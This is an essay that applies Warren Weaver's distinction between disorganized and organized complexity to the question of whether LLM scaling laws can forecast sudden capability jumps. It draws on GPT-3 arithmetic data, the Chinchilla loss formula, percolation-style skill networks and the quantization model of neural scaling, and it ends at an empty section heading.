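# Weaver's organized complexity and whether scaling laws can predict sudden capability jumps in large AI models

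## Weaver's three kinds of problem, scaling laws and capability jumps

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers improve it mainly by using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network, set during training), more training text, and more computing power. A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that gives a model's *loss*, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, from those quantities. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but some abilities appear suddenly. Models fail at a task almost completely across a wide range of sizes, then start to succeed within a short range. Such a rise is a *capability jump*, and the research literature often calls these abilities "emergent abilities". Researchers disagree about why the loss changes smoothly when the ability does not. One possible explanation starts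 from a distinction that the American mathematician Warren Weaver drew in *Science and Complexity* (1948).

The usual example of a jump is three-digit addition. In 2020 OpenAI trained eight models of nearly the same design, ranging from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3, each on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested each model on 2,000 random sums of two numbers below 1,000, after a few worked examples, and counted only exact answers as correct. Models with about 6 billion parameters or fewer got under 1% right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Across the same family of models, the loss followed its smooth curve with only small deviations.

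Memorization does not account for this. A search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems, and the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was actually calculating. It is harder to say how sudden the rise was. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is between 1.7 and 2.8 times the size of the one before it, but the last is 13 times the size of its predecessor, and OpenAI tested nothing in between. The 72 percentage points may have come all at once or steadily across that gap. The all-or-nothing marking also matters, since later researchers who rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit found a gentler rise. On most of their tasks, including trivia questions, Brown and colleagues saw fairly smooth gains rather than jumps.

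Still, addition was not the only ability that jumped. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes two other cases. DeepMind's Gopher model scored 60% at 280 billion parameters on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns 25%, while versions under 6 billion had stayed below 30%. In a family of Google models that write computer programs, the share of programs that solved the set problem rose from 6% to 13% when model size doubled, after hardly changing over the previous two orders of magnitude. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average because individual data points vary more than broad averages do. The comparison explains how a smooth average can coexist with an erratic part. It does not explain why the addition score sat near zero and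 then rose and stayed up, since daily temperatures scatter around their average. Ganguli and colleagues say it is unclear when or why such jumps happen.

### Weaver's essay

Warren Weaver lived from 1894 to 1978, according to *Warren Weaver*, Rees's (1987) memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences. Ross Wirth's introduction to a reprint of Weaver's essay *Science and complexity* says that he headed the Applied Mathematics Panel during the Second World War and later published *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* with Claude Shannon, the book that laid the foundation for information theory. Weaver wrote the nine-page essay while he was at the Rockefeller Foundation in New York. Part of the essay sorts scientific problems into three kinds.

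Problems of simplicity have two variables, or at most three or four. Weaver says that physical science before 1900 dealt mostly with these problems, and that this work led to the telephone, the automobile and the airplane. The approach was less useful in biology, because studying two variables requires holding everything else constant, and in a living thing half a dozen or several dozen quantities tend to vary at once, in ways that depend on one another.

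Around 1900 physicists went to the opposite extreme and learned to handle billions of variables together. Weaver illustrates this with billiards. Nineteenth-century mechanics can predict the path of one ball on a table and, with much more difficulty, the paths of two or three. With ten or fifteen balls, the calculation becomes impractical. With millions of balls on a very large table, the problem gets easier again. Nobody can follow a particular ball, but one can calculate how many balls per second hit a given stretch of rail, how far a ball travels on average between collisions, and how many times per second it is hit on average. Weaver calls this *disorganized complexity*. The system has a very large number of variables, each of them erratic or even unknown, but its average properties are orderly.

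The individual events need not be well understood. A life insurance company cannot predict when any one policyholder will die, and there may be no usable theory of a healthy person's accidental death. The company stays solvent because it knows how often deaths occur on average. Weaver puts telephone exchanges, the laws of heredity and the laws of thermodynamics in the same category, and adds that the method becomes more precise as the number of variables increases.

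That last remark holds only under a condition, which he illustrates by rearranging the balls. Suppose someone lines them up in a row parallel to one rail and sets them all moving at right angles to the row, along exactly parallel paths. The balls never hit each other, and they never touch two of the four rails. There are as many balls as before, and the statistical methods no longer apply. What made the averages work was the helter-skelter distribution of positions and motions. Large numbers were not enough. (The parallel row is not an example of the third kind of problem either. If anything it has gone back to being simple, since every ball repeats the motion of its neighbor.)

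Elementary statistics makes the same point in numbers. If *n* quantities each have variance σ² and every pair of them has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right].$$

If ρ is zero, this shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, but if ρ is positive, it never falls below ρσ². For example, an insurer with a million policyholders, each with a 1% chance of dying this year, expects 10,000 deaths. If the deaths are independent, the actual number will typically differ from that by about 100. If they have a correlation of just 0.01, as shared exposure to epidemics might cause, the expected number is still 10,000, but the typical error is also about 10,000, and signing up more customers hardly reduces it relative to the total. Correlation is only one way for parts to be connected, and a crude one, but the example shows that even a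 weak connection can make an average unreliable.

Weaver saw a large region that science had scarcely touched between the few variables of mechanics and the billions of statistical physics. Its problems involve a moderate number of variables, but their chief distinction is that they "show the essential feature of organization", meaning that their many factors are interrelated into a whole, so a description of average behavior leaves out what one wants to know. He calls this *organized complexity*. He asks, for example, why an evening primrose opens when it does, why one substance is a poison when another with the same atoms in a mirror-image arrangement is harmless, what the price of wheat depends on, and how to explain the behavior of a labor union. For such problems, he writes, "something more is needed than the mathematics of averages". The economist Friedrich Hayek later used the distinction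 in his own field.

Weaver thought science would have to learn to deal with organized complexity over the following fifty years, and two wartime developments made him hopeful. One was the electronic computer, part of which could already multiply ten-digit numbers far faster than a person could. The other was the mixed team. The British and American armed forces had put mathematicians, physicists and engineers to work with physiologists and psychologists on questions such as how large an Atlantic convoy should be and whether it should zigzag or make a dash for it. These teams found useful answers to problems with many connected factors, including some that nobody could measure, such as how well a bored lookout keeps watch. Weaver therefore thought organized complexity might be predictable, but not from averages alone.

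Weaver also does not claim that organized systems change suddenly, or that disorganized ones change only gradually. His definition does not cover thresholds or what happens to a system as it grows. The closest he comes is asking how much economic control it takes to prevent wide swings between prosperity and depression, and he draws no general lesson from it. The link between complexity and abruptness was added later. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) takes its general idea of emergence, in which a change of quantity brings about a change in kind, from the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and traces it back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anyone who wants to explain capability jumps with Weaver's distinction therefore has to add the premise that when the parts of a system depend on one another,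 a steady improvement in the parts can produce an abrupt change in what the whole can do.

### Loss and the scaling-law formula

The loss of a language model looks at first like one of the insurer's averages. To measure it, researchers run the model over a long text that it has not seen and record, at each token, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is

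$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text and *p* is that probability. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum; one to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. Any single prediction may be far off, but the average over millions of them is stable.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this average falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in computing power, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and proposed a formula that is still in use:

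$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because the next word is not always predictable. It should equal the entropy of natural text, which is Shannon's measure of unpredictability. The term with *N* is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with *D* is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. *A*, *B*, α and β are positive constants. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted these constants and *E* to the measured losses, using a measure of error that gives little weight to outliers.

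Under a power law, each tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the size term by the same proportion, so the absolute gains get smaller. If α were 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase would halve the term. When data is plentiful enough that its own term is negligible, a plot of the loss minus *E* against size, with logarithmic scales on both axes, is a straight line. In OpenAI's addition experiment, *D* was the same for every model, so only the size term in the formula should have changed.

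The numbers in these fits have changed from study to study. Given ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced the disagreement partly to the 2020 experiments having used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large the adjustments are at each stage of training) for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, four times its training text and the same computing budget, and it did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the resulting rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, only gives the lowest training loss for a fixed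 training budget. Developers often train small models for much longer because small models cost less to run. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to a different family of text generators, and the best balance there has 2.2 to 6.7 times more training text than Chinchilla's, with a correspondingly smaller model.

Such a fit gives a good estimate of the loss for models built and trained in the same way, within the range of sizes it came from, but it gets worse outside that range. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested this on Hoffmann and colleagues' data. When fitted to all the data, the formula described the losses well, even for the runs that used the most computing power. When fitted only to smaller runs and tested on runs with up to 50 times more computing power, it did noticeably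 worse, and the errors grew with the gap. Their own model, which also takes into account how many examples the network processes between adjustments, did better at up to 1,000 times the computing power of the runs it was fitted to. The weakness therefore lies partly in this particular formula, and loss itself may be predictable over a wider range. Still, a close fit to existing runs is weak evidence about much larger ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem, because the slope can differ between experimental settings. There is also no agreed theory to settle the matter, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says it is still unclear why this kind of loss follows a power law.

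The formula contains no term for addition or any other task. Ganguli and colleagues point out that any specific task is a tiny part of everything a model might output, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes smoothly. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that one token in a million belongs to the answer to a sum, and that a smaller model gives these tokens a probability of 1 in 150 while a larger one gives them a probability near 1. The loss on those tokens drops by about 5, but the overall loss drops by only about 0.000005, which is too small to notice on a plot. A perfectly accurate forecast of the loss is therefore compatible with a jump in addition, slow improvement or no progress at all.

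### Four averages

Loss is one average among several, and arguments about jumps go wrong when people slide from one to another. Four of them matter.

- The average over text is the loss. It blends every kind of prediction a model makes, in proportion to how often each kind turns up in the text.
- The average over test questions is a benchmark score, such as the 80% on addition. With 2,000 questions, chance in the choice of sums shifts a score by less than one percentage point in a typical case, so luck with the questions cannot explain a rise from 8% to 80%.
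- The average over training runs is what one gets by training the same model several times, changing only the seed, the number that sets the random choices in a run. For the largest models it hardly exists, since developers can usually afford to train them only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues remark. Each point on the GPT-3 addition curve is a single model. In another part of machine learning, programs that learn to play Atari games, Ganguli and colleagues cite work in which changing only the seed gave markedly different results.
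- The average over benchmarks is an index. Brown and colleagues pooled 42 benchmarks into one curve, which rises steadily with model size, though they warn against treating it as a rigorous measure. In an index of 42 equally weighted tests, a leap of 72 points on one test adds 1.7 points to the total.

Weaver's question about the billiard balls was whether they are disordered enough to average out. A model's predictions across a vast body of text may be, but the separate steps inside one addition problem are not.

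### What counts as a jump

A capability jump is a rise in one ability, over a short range of scale or training, that the earlier trend did not show. Researchers can look for jumps across scale by comparing separate models of different sizes, each at the end of its training, as in the GPT-3 case. They can also follow a single model while it trains and see an ability appear partway through. Ganguli and colleagues mention in a footnote that this has been observed on small algorithmic tasks, where it is called "grokking".

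Sudden changes during training may be connected to jumps across model sizes. If larger models reach a certain turning point after less text, and every model stops at 300 billion tokens, only the larger ones will pass it before training ends. A jump within training will then look like a jump across sizes. This needs to be shown case by case, because a sudden change during one run does not prove that final scores will also change suddenly as models get larger.

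Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and most later work starts from this definition. As scale increases, they expect scores to stay close to random guessing up to some threshold and then rise well above that level. In the GPT-3 family, they put the threshold for three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters, and for four and five digits at 175 billion. They say better training data could lower these thresholds.

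The definition requires only that an ability be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Steepness is mentioned only in the description of the graph, and nobody specified how steep the rise must be, so whether a given rise qualifies depends partly on which model sizes someone happened to train. Wei and colleagues also conclude that emergent abilities cannot be predicted "by simply extrapolating" the performance of smaller models. That rules out forecasting by extending the line of past scores on the same task, but it leaves open whether some other measurement on the smaller models would have given a warning.

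Their own example of the simple method failing is Word in Context, a test in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when shown one worked example. Brown and colleagues suspected the model's design and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM kept the same general design and scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

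## The case that capability jumps are organized complexity

Explaining capability jumps as organized complexity requires Weaver's distinction and a premise his essay lacks about how connected parts can produce sudden change. Hayek and Anderson developed related ideas outside AI, and a simple mathematical model of networks shows how a sudden rise could occur.

### Hayek's pattern predictions

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) said that Weaver's distinction "ought to be much more widely understood". He explained that the behavior of an organized structure depends on how its elements are connected, as well as on their properties and how often each kind occurs. Once connections matter, statistics about the elements cannot replace facts about each one. Without those facts, one can make only "pattern predictions", which describe general features of the structure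 that will form but not what any particular element will do.

Hayek's example was unemployment. Many economists of the time expected total demand to determine total employment, and both totals are measurable. Hayek blamed unemployment on a mismatch between the goods people wanted and the industries that had the workers, which a total cannot show. This logical point doesn't depend on his economics, and it also applies to a model's loss, because two models can make the same amount of error overall but in different places.

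Hayek's essay *The theory of complex phenomena*, finished in 1961, offers a closer parallel. He argued that we learn little from statistics about a population of computers unless we also have the programs that run on them. We could record how often the machines print a 7 and how long they take on average, and still have no idea what any of them would do with a new input. Changing one instruction in a program might barely alter those records but make every answer to a certain kind of question wrong.

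Hayek used the term *pattern prediction* for cases where a forecaster has a theory's equations and cannot fill in all the values, but can still use the equations to rule out some outcomes. Darwin's theory of evolution was one of his examples. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, separates two reasons why a forecaster may be unable to make a precise prediction. The theory may be complete but the facts out of reach, which is a data problem, or the theory may have gaps that would prevent a precise prediction even with all the facts, which is a theory problem.

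Hayek worried mostly about missing data, because the facts that determine prices are scattered among millions of people. Developers of a trained neural network have every weight stored on a disk, but they lack a theory that explains more than part of what the weights do. A forecaster who wants to know whether a larger, untrained model will add correctly lacks both the theory and the data. The data problem is also worse than the one Hayek described, because the model's weights do not exist yet. A pattern prediction might still be possible, for example that abilities requiring many connected skills appear later than abilities requiring few. Researchers could check that without knowing in advance the model size at which addition will appear.

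Forecasters would first need a way to measure how connected a set of skills is, and no standard measure exists. Okamoto (2019), in *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory*, notes that entropy is the established measure of disorganized complexity, but that none of the many proposed measures of organized complexity is generally accepted. In Okamoto's example, 1,000 characters typed at random by a chimpanzee have higher entropy than 1,000 characters of Shakespeare, but the Shakespeare is more organized. Loss is closely related to entropy, so it does not directly measure how a model's abilities fit together.

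### More is different

Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the fundamental laws of physics, but argued against the idea that someone who knows those laws can work out from them how large collections of particles behave. For example, physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry current without resistance, for 30 years before anyone explained it.

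He shows the effect of size with a series of molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid of one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms, and it turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so it has no lasting orientation. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate, though theory says it should. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, keeps its left-handed or right-handed form indefinitely. The same laws govern all of these molecules, but a chemist who studied only ammonia would have little reason to expect permanent handedness.

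This series supports the view that small systems can be a poor guide to large ones, but the rate of flipping falls gradually, not suddenly, until it is practically zero. Anderson discusses sharp changes later in the essay, when he turns to *phase transitions*, such as the freezing of a liquid into a crystal. These are mathematically sharp only in the limit of an infinite number of particles. In any finite system the change is spread over a range, although in a piece of matter large enough to hold, that range is far too small to notice. Anderson also warned that there may be no useful parallel between complexity in simple physical systems and complexity in biology or culture.

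Others have been more willing to draw the parallel. Jacob Steinhardt, whose general idea of emergence Wei and colleagues adopted, argues in *More Is Different in Other Domains* that changes of quantity produce new kinds of behavior throughout the sciences. He finds this especially common in biology, which he considers the closest comparison to machine learning, and concludes that machine-learning researchers should expect it by default. Some AI safety researchers go further and class neural networks as complex systems, along with ecosystems, brains and financial markets. They argue that such systems have too many interactions to be understood one part at a time, and that the dependence between the parts violates the assumptions behind much of statistics.

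That argument rests on resemblance, and a stronger one needs a mechanism. The resemblance gives some reason to expect surprises from larger models, but it does not let us predict which abilities will jump or when, and many of the examples from other sciences are gradual.

### What connection does to an average

In the insurance example, a weak correlation kept the average unreliable however many customers signed up. The same formula applies to skills, the component abilities that a model either has or lacks. Suppose there are 10,000 skills and a training run has a 50% chance of producing each one, so the variance σ² of each skill is 0.25. If the skills are independent, the share that a model ends up with will typically differ from 50% by only 0.5 percentage points. If every pair of skills has a correlation ρ of 0.1, the expected share is still 50%, but the typical difference is about 16 points,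 the same as for ten independent skills. In general, the average of a large number of parts with correlation ρ varies about as much as the average of 1/ρ independent parts.

If skills were correlated like this throughout a language model, its loss ought to be erratic too. Yet the losses that Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. measured lie close to smooth curves. To explain both the smooth losses and the sudden jumps, a defender of the organized-complexity view should say that the connections between skills are local. Suppose that the 10,000 skills come in 1,000 independent groups of ten, and that a model learns either all of a group or none of it. The overall share of skills learned then typically varies by only 1.6 percentage points, but on a task that needs one particular group, a model still has either all the skills it needs or none of them.

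Physicists have studied how averages become unreliable. They call a quantity *self-averaging* if a single large sample gives nearly the same value as an average over many samples. Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, explain why large samples normally self-average. In a magnet where the strength of the links between neighboring atoms varies at random, the state of each atom influences others out to some typical distance, the correlation length. Blocks of the magnet much wider than that are practically independent, so a measurement on the whole magnet is an average over all of them. Doubling the number of blocks halves the variance of that measurement.

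The argument fails near a critical point, such as the temperature at which the magnet loses its magnetism, because the correlation length grows until it is comparable to the size of the magnet and no independent blocks remain. According to *Self-Averaging, Distribution of Pseudo-Critical Temperatures and Finite Size Scaling*, a measured quantity behaves like the average of (*l*/ξ)^*d* independent measurements, where *l* is the sample's width, ξ is the correlation length and *d* is the number of dimensions. A flat sample 1,000 atoms wide with a correlation length of 10 atoms behaves like 10,000 independent regions. If the correlation length rises to 316 atoms, the same sample behaves like ten.

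Weaver said that statistical methods become more precise as the number of variables increases. Near a critical point this can be false, even though the parts and the rules connecting them have not changed. *Canonical equilibrium of mean-field O(n) models in the presence of random fields* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which the differences between samples near the transition grow relative to the average as the system gets larger. Monthus (2005), in *Random walks and polymers in the presence of quenched disorder*, connects the loss of self-averaging to the fact that each finite sample has a slightly different critical temperature. Two samples at the same temperature can therefore be on opposite sides of the transition.

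One average over a system's parts can be dependable while another average over the same parts is not. Wiseman and Domany simulated magnets on square grids up to 256 sites wide. Far from the critical point, every quantity they examined was self-averaging. At the critical point, the magnetization was not, but the energy still was, although its variance shrank more slowly with size. The energy can be compared to a model's loss and the magnetization to its ability to add, but only as an analogy, since nobody has derived one from the other.

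If language models had critical points of this kind, extending a trend would work well over long stretches of scale and fail near those points. But a correlation only makes an average vary more from sample to sample. Explaining a jump requires showing that connection can make the *expected* result rise suddenly.

### A threshold in a network of skills

Suppose each skill is a point, and a line joins two skills whenever a model can use them together. Suppose also that the lines fall at random, with an average of *c* lines per skill, and that a model can combine any two skills joined by a path of lines, however long. The skills form many small clusters when *c* is small, but most of them belong to a single big cluster when *c* is large.

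The share *S* of skills in the big cluster follows from a short argument. A skill is outside the cluster only if none of its lines leads into it. A skill has *c* lines on average, of which *cS* lead into the cluster, and when lines fall at random, the chance that there are none is e^(−*cS*). So 1 − *S* = e^(−*cS*), or

$$S = 1 - e^{-cS}.$$

For *c* up to 1, the only solution is *S* = 0. A search that starts from one skill and follows the lines outward shows why. If each skill leads to fewer than one new skill on average, the search soon ends. At *c* = 0.9, it finds about ten skills, counting the first. If each leads to more than one, the search may reach a sizable share of the network.

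Two randomly chosen skills are both in the big cluster with probability *S*². If a task needs five randomly chosen skills, the probability is *S*⁵. For a network of 10,000 skills, the approximate values are:

| Average lines per skill (*c*) | Total lines | Share in the big cluster (*S*) | Two skills (*S*²) | Five skills (*S*⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 5,500 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |
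| 1.5 | 7,500 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The first 4,500 lines barely change the chance that two random skills can be combined, and the next 5,500 raise it from about zero to 63%. No single line is special, and the average number of lines per skill rises at a constant rate throughout. The network thus supplies the premise missing from Weaver's essay, that a steady increase in connections can produce a sudden jump in capability.

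The rise is continuous, however. Just above the threshold, *S* grows in proportion to the distance from it, and *S*² rises more slowly at first. How sudden the rise looks on a plot against model size also depends on how quickly new lines appear as models grow, which the mathematics of networks does not determine. If doubling *c* took ten times as many parameters, the climb from 0 to 63% would span a factor of ten in model size. GPT-3's results on addition, where the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 13, are compatible with such a climb, but also with a much steeper one.

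### Nayak and Varshney's model

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) uses the same equation in a more detailed model of learning. Each text contains several concepts, and a language model can learn one of them if it already knows every other concept in the text. Each concept it learns makes other texts useful. The number of concepts a language model could learn is proportional to its number of parameters.

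The mathematics of this process also describes a method for recovering missing symbols in a damaged message. Nayak and Varshney use results about that method to show that model size and training text should grow equally with computing power, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found by experiment. Nayak and Varshney's model thus covers both smooth scaling and the jumps. It does not fully reproduce smooth scaling, because it gives only a lower bound on the excess loss, and there is a gap between that bound and the curve Hoffmann and colleagues measured.

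Skills are arranged in levels from basic to advanced. A model acquires an advanced skill only if it has the skill's prerequisites at the level below and has learned at least one relevant concept. Two skills at the same level become linked if the model has the prerequisites of both and the training texts have combined them often enough, in enough different ways. Once skills at a level average more than one link each, random links produce a big cluster at that level. For a task that needs *m* skills from one level, accuracy is at least *S*^*m*.

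Prerequisites make the change steeper at higher levels. Suppose every skill has two prerequisites, so that a link between two skills depends on four skills at the level below. In Nayak and Varshney's formula, the probability of a link then includes a factor of *S*⁴, where *S* is the share of lower-level skills in that level's big cluster. When *S* rises from 0.58 to 0.80, the factor rises from about 0.12 to 0.40. A 22-point gain at one level therefore more than triples the number of links at the next, which may be enough to push the next level past its own threshold. This is organized complexity in Hayek's sense, because the outcome depends on which skills require which others and not just on how many skills the model has.

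A task that draws on a single level produces a steep step in accuracy. Nayak and Varshney give an example with 100 levels of 1,000 skills each, in which different parts of a task need between two and seven skills. If the task draws on levels spread around the middle of the range, the steps blend into a smooth rise. If the levels fall into three separate bunches, accuracy rises, stays flat and then rises again. A plateau in a benchmark score could therefore be a pause before another jump, so it does not prove that models have reached their limit.

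The theory is hard to test because, with a suitable mix of levels, the model can produce a step, a smooth curve or a staircase. The shape of a benchmark curve therefore cannot confirm or refute the theory. A test would need a separate way to identify the skills a task requires, and experiments on combined skills in trained models are the natural way to do this. A steep rise is also weak evidence that skills are connected, because a model of independent skills can produce one on tasks that need many skills.

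Nayak and Varshney also make the doubtful assumption that a model can combine skill A with C if it can combine A with B and B with C. The threshold depends on this, because the big cluster is useful only if a long chain of links works as well as a short one. Translating French into Japanese by way of English loses some quality, and after twenty such steps little of the original may remain. If ability fades along the chain in the same way, a model needs more links before distant skills work together, and the rise will come later and may be more gradual.

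### Physics already predicts connected systems

The network example is also a problem for anyone relying on Weaver, because statistics predict its behavior almost perfectly even though it is a system of connected parts with a sharp threshold. A forecaster who knows *c* can calculate the size of the big cluster without examining individual skills.

Physicists have predicted the behavior of real connected systems for decades. Surya Ganguli (2026) (not the Ganguli of *Predictability and Surprise*) describes condensed matter physics as a field that arose to analyze large numbers of interacting atoms, with questions such as why metals conduct and why water is wet. Although the atoms in a magnet are connected, physicists can predict how its magnetism changes near the critical temperature. They can also predict how unreliable an average will be. Wiseman and Domany developed a theory of how the differences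 between samples change with the size of the samples at the critical point. It agreed very well with their simulations for the energy and for the magnet's response to an outside field, but the evidence for other quantities was weaker.

So the fact that parts are connected does not mean that statistics must fail. Weaver's phrase "the mathematics of averages" is too broad, because the number *c* is also an average, though one taken over connections. The view can defend only a narrower claim, that averages over the separate parts are not enough and a forecaster has to measure something about how the parts are connected. Loss is an average over separate predictions, and nobody has shown how to calculate anything like *c* from it.

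Magnets are also easier for physicists to analyze than language models. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish "knowledge-out" systems, such as gases and crystals, in which complex behavior comes from many similar parts following simple rules, from "knowledge-in" systems, which include organisms, economies and language models. In knowledge-in systems, much of the complexity comes from outside, and learning or evolution adjusts the parts individually. The magnets in Wiseman and Domany's simulations have links of unequal strength, but a coin flip decides the strength of each link. Training sets the connections in a language model according to what is in the text, so an average over random networks may describe the trained model poorly.

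This reply weakens the objection, but it also weakens the view's best example, because Nayak and Varshney's threshold depends on random links. A network with the same average number of links in a different arrangement can have a different threshold. Someone who defends organized complexity by saying that language models are nothing like random networks therefore can't rely on the numbers in the table, only on the general lesson that thresholds are possible.

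### Emergence without a jump

Krakauer and colleagues have a more basic complaint about how AI researchers talk about emergence. In the study of complex systems, they say, a property is emergent when it allows a new and much shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. One can describe water by tracking the position and momentum of every molecule, or by using fluid dynamics, which needs only bulk properties such as mass and pressure. The fluid description is emergent because it works without the molecular details. Emergence in this sense doesn't require an abrupt change, although a phase transition can be one sign that a new description has become available.

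Some researchers doubt that jumps in benchmark scores are phase transitions. Physicists can produce a phase transition in a magnet by changing one quantity, its temperature. "Scale" is plotted as one quantity, but it stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a vast collection of interdependent text, or both. It is also unclear whether abilities have distinct phases, or whether a jump reflects any general reorganization inside the network. Test scores cannot settle these questions, so the researchers ask for evidence about the mechanism that produces the scores.

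Krakauer and colleagues see a better candidate in OthelloGPT, an example that involves no scaling. Researchers trained this network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Such a representation would be a compact description that the network can use. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this example, because a later study concluded that the network relied on a large collection of rules of thumb, and because the evidence that the representation causes the correct predictions is weak.

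They distinguish three things that people often confuse: connection between parts, a sudden rise in ability, and emergence. They give the example of a computer program that works only when it is complete. Adding the last missing control loop improves the program suddenly, but they deny that this makes the improvement emergent. The example illustrates the organized-complexity view well, because the program's parts depend on one another and each addition is small, yet the last one makes the whole program work. A defender of the view can accept their definition of emergence and stop calling jumps emergent.

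Doing so weakens the view's appeal, much of which comes from Anderson. Krakauer and colleagues read his "more is different" as a claim about new descriptions, and on that reading he gives no general reason to expect jumps. Emergence may even make forecasting easier. Engineers can predict the flow of water through a pipe without following the molecules. If a network contained a similarly compact mechanism for addition, researchers who found it could predict which sums the model would get right without tracking billions of weights.

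## The case that many independent skills are enough

Independent skills can produce sudden jumps in ability, just as a network of connected skills can. Suppose each skill switches on abruptly at its own point, and a model's loss combines the effects of many thousands of skills. Each switch changes the total too little to notice, so the loss falls smoothly. In Weaver's terms this is disorganized complexity, like an insurer knowing the death rate but not who will die. If this view is right, a forecaster who watches only the average loss will miss jumps even though nothing in the model is organized.

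### The quantization model

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a theory that produces scaling laws. The paper calls the skills *quanta*, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. The theory assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that some skills help with more predictions than others, and that a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. It also assumes that how often each skill is needed to predict text follows a power law, so a few skills are needed constantly and very many are needed rarely.

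Number the skills from the most frequent to the least. The share of predictions that depend on the *k*-th skill is

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(a+1)}}{\zeta(a+1)},$$

where *a* is a positive number and ζ(*a*+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction depends on exactly one skill, and that lacking the skill adds the same amount, Δ, to the loss on that prediction. A model that has learned the first *n* skills still pays this penalty on all the others, so its loss exceeds the floor *E* by

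$$L_n - E = \Delta\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx \frac{\Delta}{a\,\zeta(a+1)}\,n^{-a}.$$

The last step replaces the sum with the integral of *k*^−(*a*+1) from *n* to infinity, which is *n*^−*a*/*a*. The loss is therefore a power law in the number of skills learned, even though the model learned each skill in a single step.

Michaud and colleagues relate skills to model size by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. A model with ten times the parameters then holds ten times as many skills, and the excess loss is proportional to *N*^−*a*. This is the size term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with α equal to *a*.

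For data, they assume that a model needs to see some fixed number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. A training text of *D* tokens contains about *Dp*ₖ examples of the *k*-th skill, so the last skill the model learns is the one for which *Dp*ₙ = τ. Because *p*ₙ is proportional to *n*^−(*a*+1), the number of skills learned grows as (*D*/τ)^(1/(*a*+1)). Putting this into *n*^−*a* gives

$$L - E \propto D^{-a/(a+1)}.$$

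The exponent for data is smaller than the exponent for size because each remaining skill is rarer than the last, so the model has to train on more text to get τ examples of it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same account of skills to argue that model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit how many skills a model can learn, since repeating a text adds no new rare skills.

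By the same formula, learning the *k*-th skill lowers the excess loss by a fraction of about *a*/*k*. At *a* = 0.1, the thousandth skill lowers it by about 0.01%, and halving the excess loss requires 1,024 times as many skills. But on the predictions that depend on the thousandth skill, the loss drops by the full Δ.

The comparison with insurance is inexact because, in the quantization model, a network always learns skills in order of frequency, starting with the most common. Michaud and colleagues therefore suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. This would require knowing the frequencies of individual skills as well as the average, but not how the skills connect.

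### How steep steps make a gentle slope

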